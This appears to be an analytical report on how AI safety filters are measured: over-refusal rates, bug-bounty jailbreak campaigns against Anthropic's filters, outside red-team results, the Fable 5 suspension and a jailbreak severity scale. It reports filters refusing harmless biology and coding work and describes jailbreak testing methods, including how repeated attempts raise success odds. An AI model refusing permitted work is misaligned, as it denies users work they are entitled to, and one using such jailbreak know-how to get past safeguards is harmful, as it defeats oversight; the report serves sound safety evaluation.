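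When the purpose of a request is doubtful, the model is better placed than a filter to adjust the answer, because the model writes it. OpenAI developed this idea in safe-completions, a training method it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had taught its models to comply or refuse based on the request. Safe-completions training instead penalises answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse violations, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful. If a user asks about a dual-use procedure, the model can explain the general principle, leave out the operational details and suggest a safer route.

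The user's purpose remains unknown under safe completion, but it matters less because the answer should be acceptable whoever receives it. A student may get most of what she wanted. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than its earlier model o3, especially on dual-use requests, but the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI still uses other safeguards as well. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse some biology requests and runs filters beside it. A professional who needs the details that the model leaves out has to apply for verified access, whether she receives a safe completion or a fallback.

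The table follows a request through these steps, using Anthropic's system except where it names OpenAI.

| Step | What it reads | What it reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Filter check before the answer | The request, earlier messages, and any files, memory or search results | Nothing; this is the first judgement |
| Exchange filter during the answer | The same material and the answer so far | Its own score, as the answer grows |
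| Second stage of a cascade | The exchange that the first stage flagged | Whether the flag was right under the same rules |
| Fallback | The same request, plus the partial answer if the response is streaming | Which model answers, but not whether the block was right |
| Later turns, for about an hour | A fingerprint of the conversation | Usually nothing; the request goes straight to the fallback model |
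| Safe-completions (OpenAI) | The request and the model's own answer | How much detail to give |
| Account trust signals | Information about the account, which Anthropic does not specify | Presumably how readily the filter blocks that account |
| Verification programme | The applicant's identity, organisation and intended work | Which safeguards apply to that customer |
| Investigation of an account | Stored conversations, location, affiliation and signs of concealment | Whether the account may continue, and with which models |
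| User reports and revision of the constitution | Reported blocks and the advice of experts | Which tasks the filter should block in future |

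## How often do they block harmless work, and how is that measured?

Anthropic can learn from user reports that a filter has blocked harmless work, but not how often it does so. Measuring that requires a rate, and published rates use different denominators. Anthropic's own figures include 0.05% of queries in a trial in December 2025 and fewer than 5% of sessions when Fable 5 launched six months later. Outside testers of Fable 5 have recorded blocks on anything from 2% of office-style tasks to nearly every question about biology.

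### Three rates from the same blocks

Suppose a filter screens a million exchanges, ten of which contain restricted content. It blocks 500, including all ten, so the other 490 blocks are mistakes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate: the share of all exchanges that the filter blocks | 500 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| False-positive rate: the share of allowed exchanges that it blocks | 490 ÷ 999,990 | 0.049% |
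| Share of blocks that are wrong | 490 ÷ 500 | 98% |

The first two rates are almost equal because almost all the traffic is harmless, so a low flag rate guarantees a low false-positive rate, at least on average. The third rate is very different, even though it describes the same filter on the same traffic. Only ten of the million exchanges should be blocked, so any filter that blocks 500 is wrong in at least 98% of its blocks. To be right at least half the time, a filter could block at most 20 exchanges.

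The 98% depends heavily on the assumption that ten exchanges are harmful. If 400 were restricted and the filter caught them all, only 100 of the 500 blocks would be wrong, or 20%, and the flag rate would still be 0.05%. Broader rules also lower the share of wrong blocks, because more blocks then count as correct, including those that stop a hired penetration tester. Anthropic publishes its flag rates without the number of restricted exchanges or the share of blocks that were wrong.

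An average can also hide a high rate for a small group. If 1% of the million exchanges concern biology and all 500 blocks fall among them, the filter stops one biology exchange in 20. Anthropic expected a similar concentration from the hidden restrictions on language-model research that it briefly ran on Fable 5. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that the company estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restrictions would affect roughly 30% of it. They probably send more than average, which would make the share lower, but still far above 0.03%.

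The meaning of a block rate also depends on the unit it is measured in. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on a personal blog, points out that Anthropic gave its launch figure per session, and a session can be a short chat or an eight-hour job. If 5% of ten-request chats contain a block, and every request has the same independent chance of causing one, that chance is about 0.5%. An autonomous job that makes 200 requests would then have a 64% chance of at least one block. Real blocks cluster in certain subjects, so the chance would be lower for most long jobs and much higher for a few.

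### Calibration and silent trials

Anthropic's researchers usually fix the flag rate before they test anything else. Cunningham and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. With 50,000 conversations, for example, the threshold would go just below the 50th highest score. They then measured how many attacks each filter missed. The comparison is fair because every filter disrupts ordinary users about equally. But the researchers chose the 0.1% rate, so it is not evidence of a filter's accuracy.

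The method assumes that nearly everything in WildChat is harmless and that Claude's users ask for similar things. The second assumption held up reasonably well. Two systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real queries to Claude. WildChat is less useful for predicting how often specialists will be refused, because a general collection of chats presumably contains little professional biology or security work.

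A silent trial, or shadow deployment, shows how many live conversations a filter would have stopped. In Anthropic's December 2025 trial, the filters would have stopped 0.05% of conversations, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with 0.38% for the first version.

| System | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| First version, as announced in February 2025 | 0.38% | Extra refusals compared with Claude without filters, in 5,000 conversations |
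| Anthropic's later rebuild of that design | 0.073% | Refused queries in the first week of use |
| Single exchange filter | 0.038% | Refused queries in the first week of use |
| First cascade | 0.036% | Refused queries in the first week of use |
| Production system | 0.050% | Queries flagged in the silent trial |

The 0.38% is an increase over what Claude refused without the filter. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that is 19 more refusals, a difference Anthropic said was not statistically significant. The figure excludes conversations that the filter flagged but Claude would have refused anyway, so the filter's full flag rate may have been higher. It was measured on an updated version of the filter, not on the prototype that withstood the two-month bug bounty, which Anthropic acknowledged refused too many harmless queries.

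The 0.073% comes from a different system with the same design. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old pair of filters to compare with their newer designs. They gave it rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The first version's chemistry filters had looser limits.

So the old design was already at 0.073% before anyone added an exchange filter or a probe. Most of the apparent drop from 0.38% to 0.05% must have come from something else, such as the stricter threshold, better training data or the different way of counting. The production system refuses about a third less than the rebuild. It refuses more than the two designs in between, but Cunningham and colleagues accept this because it was the hardest to get past and needed by far the least compute. The rates also come from different periods and from filters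 guarding different models, so a gap as small as 0.036% versus 0.038% means very little.

Someone would have to read a random sample of the exchanges flagged in a silent trial to separate mistakes from correct blocks. A few hundred would be enough to estimate the share of mistakes to within a few percentage points. The trial may also undercount the blocks users would encounter, because a person whose request is blocked often rephrases it and may trigger the filter again.

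### Benchmarks of harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Everyday traffic contains few hard cases, so researchers collect them in benchmarks. Hasan and Biswas describe two of the best known in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look dangerous. A system over-refuses when it refuses the harmless prompts.

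Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, measuring the models' own refusals with no separate filter. Their results show how much an over-refusal rate depends on the test. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on BOLD, a set of prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Each figure applies only to that collection of prompts, and users who write few prompts of that kind will see a different rate.

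Across the 21 models, the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with how often a model complied with harmful requests (r = −0.032). The model that refused most, Airavata, still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of the harmful prompts. This is consistent with the trade-off described earlier, which applies to one filter at different thresholds. Different systems can differ in how well they distinguish harmful from harmless content, and a system that does this poorly can make both errors often.

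Benchmarks for response filters work in much the same way, except that the filter judges an answer a model has already written. Lenin and colleagues ran HaloGuard 2.0 on six of these benchmarks, using the same decision rule for all six. The last column below is calculated from their rates and the size of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
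| HarmBench | 0.0% | 0 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.9% | 69 |
| XSTest-Response | 5.4% | 20 |
| SafeRLHF | 17.7% | 474 |
| BeaverTails | 18.3% | 235 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.0% | 113 |

HaloGuard's pooled rate is 14.3%, nearly 300 times the 0.05% from Anthropic's silent trial, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. HaloGuard covers far more subjects, and these benchmarks are full of material close to its boundaries, while Anthropic's figure comes from a month of ordinary use. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of benchmarks, since over half of the wrong flags come from the largest one, SafeRLHF.

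The rate of false alarms also varies by language. The multilingual version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.7% of safe responses in English, 10.0% in Thai and 12.8% in Hindi, on translations of the same conversations. Someone using a chatbot in Hindi would get nearly three times as many false alarms from this filter as someone using it in English, a difference that the 6.1% average over 17 languages doesn't show.

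### Why harmless answers get flagged

Lenin and colleagues divide false positives into three kinds because each needs different training data to fix.

A *boundary* false positive is a legitimate answer that the filter flags even though it falls just inside the rules. For example, the filter may flag an explanation of how to defend against an exploit because it shares a topic and vocabulary with instructions for using one. More examples of permitted answers at different levels of detail help, as long as they are accompanied by restricted answers on the same topics.

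A *baseline* false positive is flagged text unrelated to the restricted subject. In responses, the usual cause is a word with two meanings, such as "coke" for the drink, or a phrase like "kill the lights". Lenin and colleagues wrote extra harmless training examples using such words.

A *prompt-driven* false positive occurs when the filter flags a safe answer because the question sounded harmful. The matched-pair test in the previous section exposed this fault.

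The corrective training reduced false positives on the six benchmarks by 38%, from 1,465 to 912. Misses also fell, from 30.2% of harmful responses to 19.5%. Raising the threshold alone could not have reduced both, so the filter became better at separating harmful responses from harmless ones. However, Lenin and colleagues designed the corrective data partly around mistakes on these same benchmarks. They screened out copies and near-copies of the test items, but the filter may still have improved more on these benchmarks than it would on unfamiliar text. On Aegis 2.0, false positives barely fell, from 27.7% to 27.0%.

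Some of the mistakes were in the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of the filter, including both false alarms and misses. They judged 66.6% to be genuine errors. In 19.4% of cases the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18.1% the benchmark and HaloGuard's constitution defined harm differently. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes.) HaloGuard's rules, for instance, treat an insulting reply as safe if it gives no dangerous help, whereas a toxicity test would count it as harmful.

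By this audit, about a third of the filter's apparent errors were not errors under its own rules. Lenin and colleagues were assessing their own product, so they had a reason to be generous, and they don't say how many of the disputed cases were false alarms. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into differences of a point or two between filters on these benchmarks, because a filter that followed its constitution perfectly would not get a perfect score.

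### Fable 5 at launch

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with filters that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first.

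The 5% is the share of sessions flagged, counting both correct and mistaken blocks. Anthropic based it on early data and published it on the day the model became generally available, so it can't reflect much use by the public. It also covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, a much wider scope than the weapons filters in the December trial, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how much the filters' accuracy changed.

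Complaints appeared within a day. Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one session, he had typed only "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Other users told Anthropic they had trouble with editing a security architect's résumé and with laboratory management software. Claburn asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer, but a spokesperson later acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict. Silicon Canals quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

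Such reports show that a kind of mistake happens, but they can't show how often, because people seldom post about requests that go through. Famulare's case is especially hard to interpret. He said it involved no files or tool calls, so it is unclear what the filter reacted to, and the problem may have been specific to his account.

A small test by a pseudonymous writer, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, is more systematic. The writer took 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and put each one to Fable 5 in a fresh Claude Code session. The filter blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

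| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct, but 36% isn't a general false-positive rate. The writer expected the virology questions to be flagged and included them for comparison. Without them, the filter blocked 32 of 105, or about 30%. Even that rate depends on the mix of subjects the writer chose, since a test with only mathematics would have given 0% and one with only biology 100%.

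Fifteen questions per subject is also a small sample. The writer emphasises that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but if both had the same true rate, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. The broad pattern is harder to explain by chance. The filter blocked biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while all 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics went through in the same tool that Famulare was using. This suggests that blocked greetings were not a general problem.

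Larger tests found the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of the tasks in its test of office-style work. The Decoder reported a rate of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

In *Claude Fable 5*, Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused biology and cyber questions at a high rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, puts that rate at nearly 100%. It also reports two scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filter must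 have stopped at least 37.6% of the set. Evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because most people were not asking graduate-level science questions, and those who did could be blocked most of the time. The testers, like Anthropic, counted every fallback without separating correct blocks from mistaken ones. That distinction hardly matters for exam questions, because the questions are public and nobody needs Fable 5 to find the answers.

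### The biology update in August

Most of the biology blocks were an intentional part of Anthropic's safety margin, so retraining on the same rules would not have removed them. On 7 August, after the constitution rewrite described earlier, Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its own testing across its products.

It did not publish the share of sessions that included a biology fallback before or after the update, so an 85% reduction could mean, for example, a drop from 3% to 0.45% or from 1% to 0.15%. It also gave no false-positive rate for the new filter. It did not say how much restricted content the filter misses, only that it had verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

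The 85% drop in biology fallbacks gives a rough estimate of the share of blocks that were wrong, a figure that is usually missing. If the new filter catches all the restricted content that the old one caught, then at least 85% of the old fallbacks were for content that the new rules allow. Some of the remaining 15% were presumably mistakes too, since Anthropic still blocks a narrower range of requests that are very likely harmless. But if the new filter misses more restricted content, part of the drop reflects weaker protection, and the share of wrong blocks may have been lower than 85%. Anthropic could settle this by publishing both filters' miss rates on the same test set.

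### Figures since the update

Later tests suggest that the update left professional biology largely blocked. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran its own benchmarks on Fable 5.1 after the model's release in September. The model refused every long-horizon task and nearly all tasks on biosecurity and developing treatments. It refused more often in areas such as antimicrobial resistance and how viruses adapt to their hosts. Anthropic intends to block much of this work, so many of these refusals would not count as false positives under its rules, even if every task was legitimate.

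In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens when it ran Fable 5.1 on its index. This isn't directly comparable to the 8% recorded in June, which was a share of tasks. A task in which Opus wrote only the last paragraph would count in full toward the June figure but add very little to the September one.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals "remain frequent" on tasks related to biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, 23 of 267 tasks (8.6%) needed a fallback model. The score was 85.02% with fallback models and 79.03% when Vals AI counted those 23 tasks as failures. The difference corresponds to 16 tasks, so the weaker fallback models completed 16 of the 23. For those 16, the block probably did little more than add time and expense. The other seven failed, but Fable 5.1 might have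 failed them too, and the score with fallbacks doesn't show whether it would have.

The nearest comparison for OpenAI is the SecureBio test described earlier, in which GPT-6 Astra failed to answer 4.7% of the harmless biology requests. SecureBio used different questions from Vals AI and LatchBio, so the result doesn't establish that OpenAI's filters are more accurate than Anthropic's. But unlike the fallback counts for Fable 5, the test separates harmless requests from those that SecureBio thought the system should refuse.

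Since September 2026, customers can also be charged for a mistaken block. Anthropic charges for some early blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but only in biology, distillation and frontier language-model development, the categories where it reports its lowest false-positive rates. Biology's inclusion is surprising because users complained only three months earlier that it was unusable. The August update is part of the explanation, but the definition of a false positive probably matters too. If the rules restrict dual-use research, blocking a legitimate virologist's request doesn't count as a false positive, and she pays for it. Anthropic has published how its categories rank but not the rates themselves, so customers can't work out how many of these charges are for mistakes.

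## How much harmful output gets through, and how is that measured?

Developers estimate how often filters miss harmful requests mainly by staging attacks. Usually only the person who wanted the harmful answer knows about a miss, and that person has good reason to keep quiet, whereas a customer whose harmless request is blocked notices and can complain. In the most detailed published results, testers made about 1.7 million attempts on four designs of Anthropic's filters and found 21 serious weaknesses.

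### Why ordinary traffic reveals so little

A reviewer can estimate what share of blocks are mistaken by reading a few hundred blocked exchanges. The same approach fails for misses because they are so rare. If one passed exchange in a million contained restricted content, a reviewer would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one. She would also have to recognise it, although the attacker had disguised it well enough to get past a filter. A second filter could check the passed exchanges instead, but it would probably miss many of the same things if it was trained on the same rules.

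Investigations of suspicious accounts find some misuse, but they often begin with a filter flag, so they are least likely to find people who never triggered one.

Even a few misses could matter. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

### How the paid testers worked

Cunningham and colleagues gave outside testers access to a guarded Claude model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, one way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most of the questions. They submitted their results with an estimate of the hours spent. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

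Language models graded the answers. For each question, they used answers from a model without safeguards to write a rubric listing the key pieces of information. An answer's score is the number of rubric items it contains, and the answer counts as harmful if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it produces harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

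Suppose the unguarded model scores 16 on each of the eight questions. An attack that scores 8 on six of them counts as a high-risk vulnerability, but one that scores 16 on five and zero on the other three doesn't, even though it extracts 80 items rather than 48. The definition suits a search for universal jailbreaks, but the count leaves out narrower attacks that may reveal more about a single weapon. Because every item counts equally, an answer can also pass without the one step that makes the rest usable.

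### Did the filters steadily improve?

The table gives the results for the four designs. The intervals in the last column follow from the counts.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, as rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
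| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The rate falls with each design, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. But the production system's rate is based on only one discovery. If a second tester had succeeded, that rate would have been 0.0101, worse than the rates for the two designs before it.

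An exact Poisson interval shows how uncertain these rates are. It treats discoveries as rare, independent events and finds the range of true rates that fit the count. Write m for the number of discoveries that a design's true rate would produce on average in the attempts made. With one actual discovery, the limits of m solve

1 − e⁻ᵐ = 0.025  and  e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.025

One discovery would be surprisingly many if m were at its lower limit, 0.025, and surprisingly few if m were at its upper limit, 5.57. Dividing both limits by 198 gives the production system's interval per thousand attempts, which overlaps most of the first version's interval.

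Two designs can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The first version and the production system together had 14 discoveries in 893,000 attempts. If both were equally hard to break, the production system would have had at most one of those discoveries about 15% of the time. Combining the three later designs gives stronger evidence, with eight discoveries in 993,000 attempts against the first version's 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would favour the later designs at least this much about 4.5% of the time. The counts therefore moderately support the claim that the later designs are harder to break than the first, but give almost no support to any ranking among the later three. The production system would have needed about 560,000 attempts, with still only one discovery, for its interval to fall entirely below the first version's.

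The most serious attacks got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level. Testers found four of these against the first version, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates, and one against the single-exchange filter, after 100 hours. They found none against either cascade. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result for the cascades therefore shows only that its own participants did not find one.

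Cunningham and colleagues also note that the production system lasted longest before its first high-risk vulnerability was found, at 30 hours. This comparison favours a system with few known vulnerabilities, because the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time, even if every attack is equally hard to find.

### Why an attempt is a poor unit

The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because they assume that attempts are independent, and they clearly are not. The production system's 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. At that rate, most of the attempts must have been small variations or automated retries. The number of independent trials is probably closer to the number of different attack ideas, or even the number of skilled testers.

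The protocol also changed between designs. Cunningham and colleagues first gave testers credits to spend on queries, then switched to free access for both cascades. Free retries probably lower the number of discoveries per attempt, even if the filter is no better. In the later tests, testers also received practice questions with their rubrics and were offered larger rewards for universal jailbreaks, which should have made the tests harder for the filters to withstand. Four of the eight target questions were also new. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

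The amount of harmful output that gets through depends heavily on how long a jailbreak keeps working, which even a precise rate per attempt would not measure. Most attempts go into finding a jailbreak, and a universal one can then work on question after question until the developer closes it. The production system's rate of one discovery in 198,000 attempts therefore doesn't mean that Claude answers one dangerous request in 198,000.

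The quality of the answers also matters. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that got past the first version on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker using either would therefore get much less reliable help than an ordinary user. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests, as they warn, that attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

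### Tests on fixed sets

Running every filter on the same stored attacks removes much of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues did this with the roughly 7,000 red-teaming exchanges described earlier, and their best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. If the exchanges were independent, random error would be about 0.3 percentage points either way. The exchanges came only from testers whose work had never entered the training data, which reduces the risk that a filter had memorised a tester's style.

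But stored attacks can't adapt to a new filter. Their inventors were trying to beat earlier filters, and a new one may have weaknesses they had no reason to look for. Testing on stored exchanges also skips the live serving software, where a bug can let harmful text through however good the filter is. The set is best for comparing filters, and the 1.4% figure is a poor predictor of what a determined attacker would achieve.

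Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports results for Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a fixed test of whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack. Anthropic ran each of the ten challenges five times under the safeguards for different customers.

| Safeguards | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
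| Verified defenders (Defense Access) | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Verified attack testers (Red Team Access) | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The last row shows how much the filters prevented, since the model completed 68% of the trials when nothing blocked it. The ordinary filters missed none of the attacks, but a filter with a true miss rate of 7% would catch 50 out of 50 about once in 40 tests. Repeating ten challenges five times gives less information than 50 different challenges would. More importantly, this is a capability benchmark, and Help Net Security doesn't mention any attempt to disguise the tasks. The result is good evidence that the filters recognise an open request for a cyberattack, but little evidence about whether they resist jailbreaks.

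Anyone can run open-weight filters, so outsiders can check how many harmful answers the filters miss. The table shows the developers' own results for HaloGuard 2.0, with approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

| Benchmark | Harmful answers | Missed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 282 | 30.1% | 85 |
| SafeRLHF | 3,300 | 21.1% | 696 |
| BeaverTails | 1,734 | 19.4% | 336 |
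| Aegis 2.0 | 394 | 7.9% | 31 |
| HarmBench | 200 | 7.0% | 14 |
| XSTest-Response | 78 | 6.4% | 5 |

Lenin and colleagues find that the many adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest are much easier to recognise than the harmful answers to them. Their separate request filter scores an F1 of 95.9 on the benchmark's prompts, while HaloGuard 2.0 scores 71.9 on the answers. An operator who uses both filters should therefore miss less than 30.1%, but Lenin and colleagues have not yet tested the two together on the same benchmark. They also audited the errors and found that some apparent misses are mistakes in the benchmark labels or disagreements about what counts as harmful.

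Miss rates also vary widely by language. The multilingual version of HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. Hindi speakers get both more false alarms and less protection. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because reducing one kind of error increases the other.

None of this shows that HaloGuard is 20 times worse than Anthropic's probe, which has a much narrower scope.

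### What outside testers found

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, ran the same attacks on four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models, on subjects including chemical, biological and cyber threats. FAR.AI found none against the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence for Anthropic's filters than Anthropic's own comparisons, because FAR.AI tested several companies' models under the same conditions. However, FAR.AI had worked on the filters before, as Cunningham and colleagues thank it for red-teaming earlier versions.

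Here too, failing to find a universal jailbreak didn't prove that none existed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Earlier research by one of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. FAR.AI's result and the GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreak are compatible if the strongest models resist common attacks but remain vulnerable to more specialised ones.

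Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in late 2026, measures the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon from each of 54 models. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, Gemini's is 6.2%. These are the only figures in this section that directly compare OpenAI's and Google's systems, but each covers a model and its safeguards together, so a filter's contribution can't be separated out.

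The success rate per attempt also understates the risk from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may suspend the account first. Still, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

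The figure was much higher in the SecureBio test of GPT-6 Astra described earlier, where the system gave substantive answers to 17.1% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio's standard for refusal may be stricter than OpenAI's, so OpenAI may have meant to allow some of these answers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 went offline three days after its release because of a single reported jailbreak. When the US government learned of the report, by Amazon researchers, it issued an export-control order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026.

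The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The public account of the government's reasons comes mostly from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, says that the government's letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail and that the government had given its evidence only verbally. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop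 nearly all new releases in the industry.

Anthropic's later tests of weaker models supported its claim that the findings were nothing new. Anthropic therefore classed the jailbreak as minor, meaning that it mostly gave access to work that the filter blocks only as a precaution. That reasonably describes the vulnerability searches but fits the one exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic's July rules treat exploit development as high-risk dual use.

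The report also showed what Fable 5 did in a few cases, not the most the technique could have made it do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but it has not published how widely it tried the technique on harder tasks. A government official who had to decide quickly might have worried more about those tasks than about the flaws in the report.

Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams tested Anthropic's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Afterwards, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic reports both judgements without counts of attempts or discoveries,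 so they can't be compared with the results in the table of four designs.

Critics put more weight on how harmful even a limited failure can be. AI Frontiers argues that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk subjects are still dangerous, citing the Fable 5 case, and says that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that some narrow jailbreaks are harmful but rates their severity as low to moderate because they give an attacker only a specific kind of help.

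Anthropic says its new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it accepted more false alarms in routine coding to achieve this. It doesn't say how many trials it based this figure on or how much the prompts varied. If the technique still worked 1% of the time and each try were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make repeated attempts less useful. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it doesn't show that the new filter is better against others.

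### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute in June was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that organisations know what to fix first. CVSS is the security industry's scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

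After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz reported that it would also open a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which security researchers report flaws, for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic published in July, scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that needs an expert to sort the good results from the bad scores lower.
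- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

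According to SecurityBrief UK, the four scores add up to an initial rating, from informational (CJS-0) to critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the rating, for example if the problem will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. In the earlier Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that made a model find the flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but rates CJS-0 today, although the model's behaviour is essentially the same.

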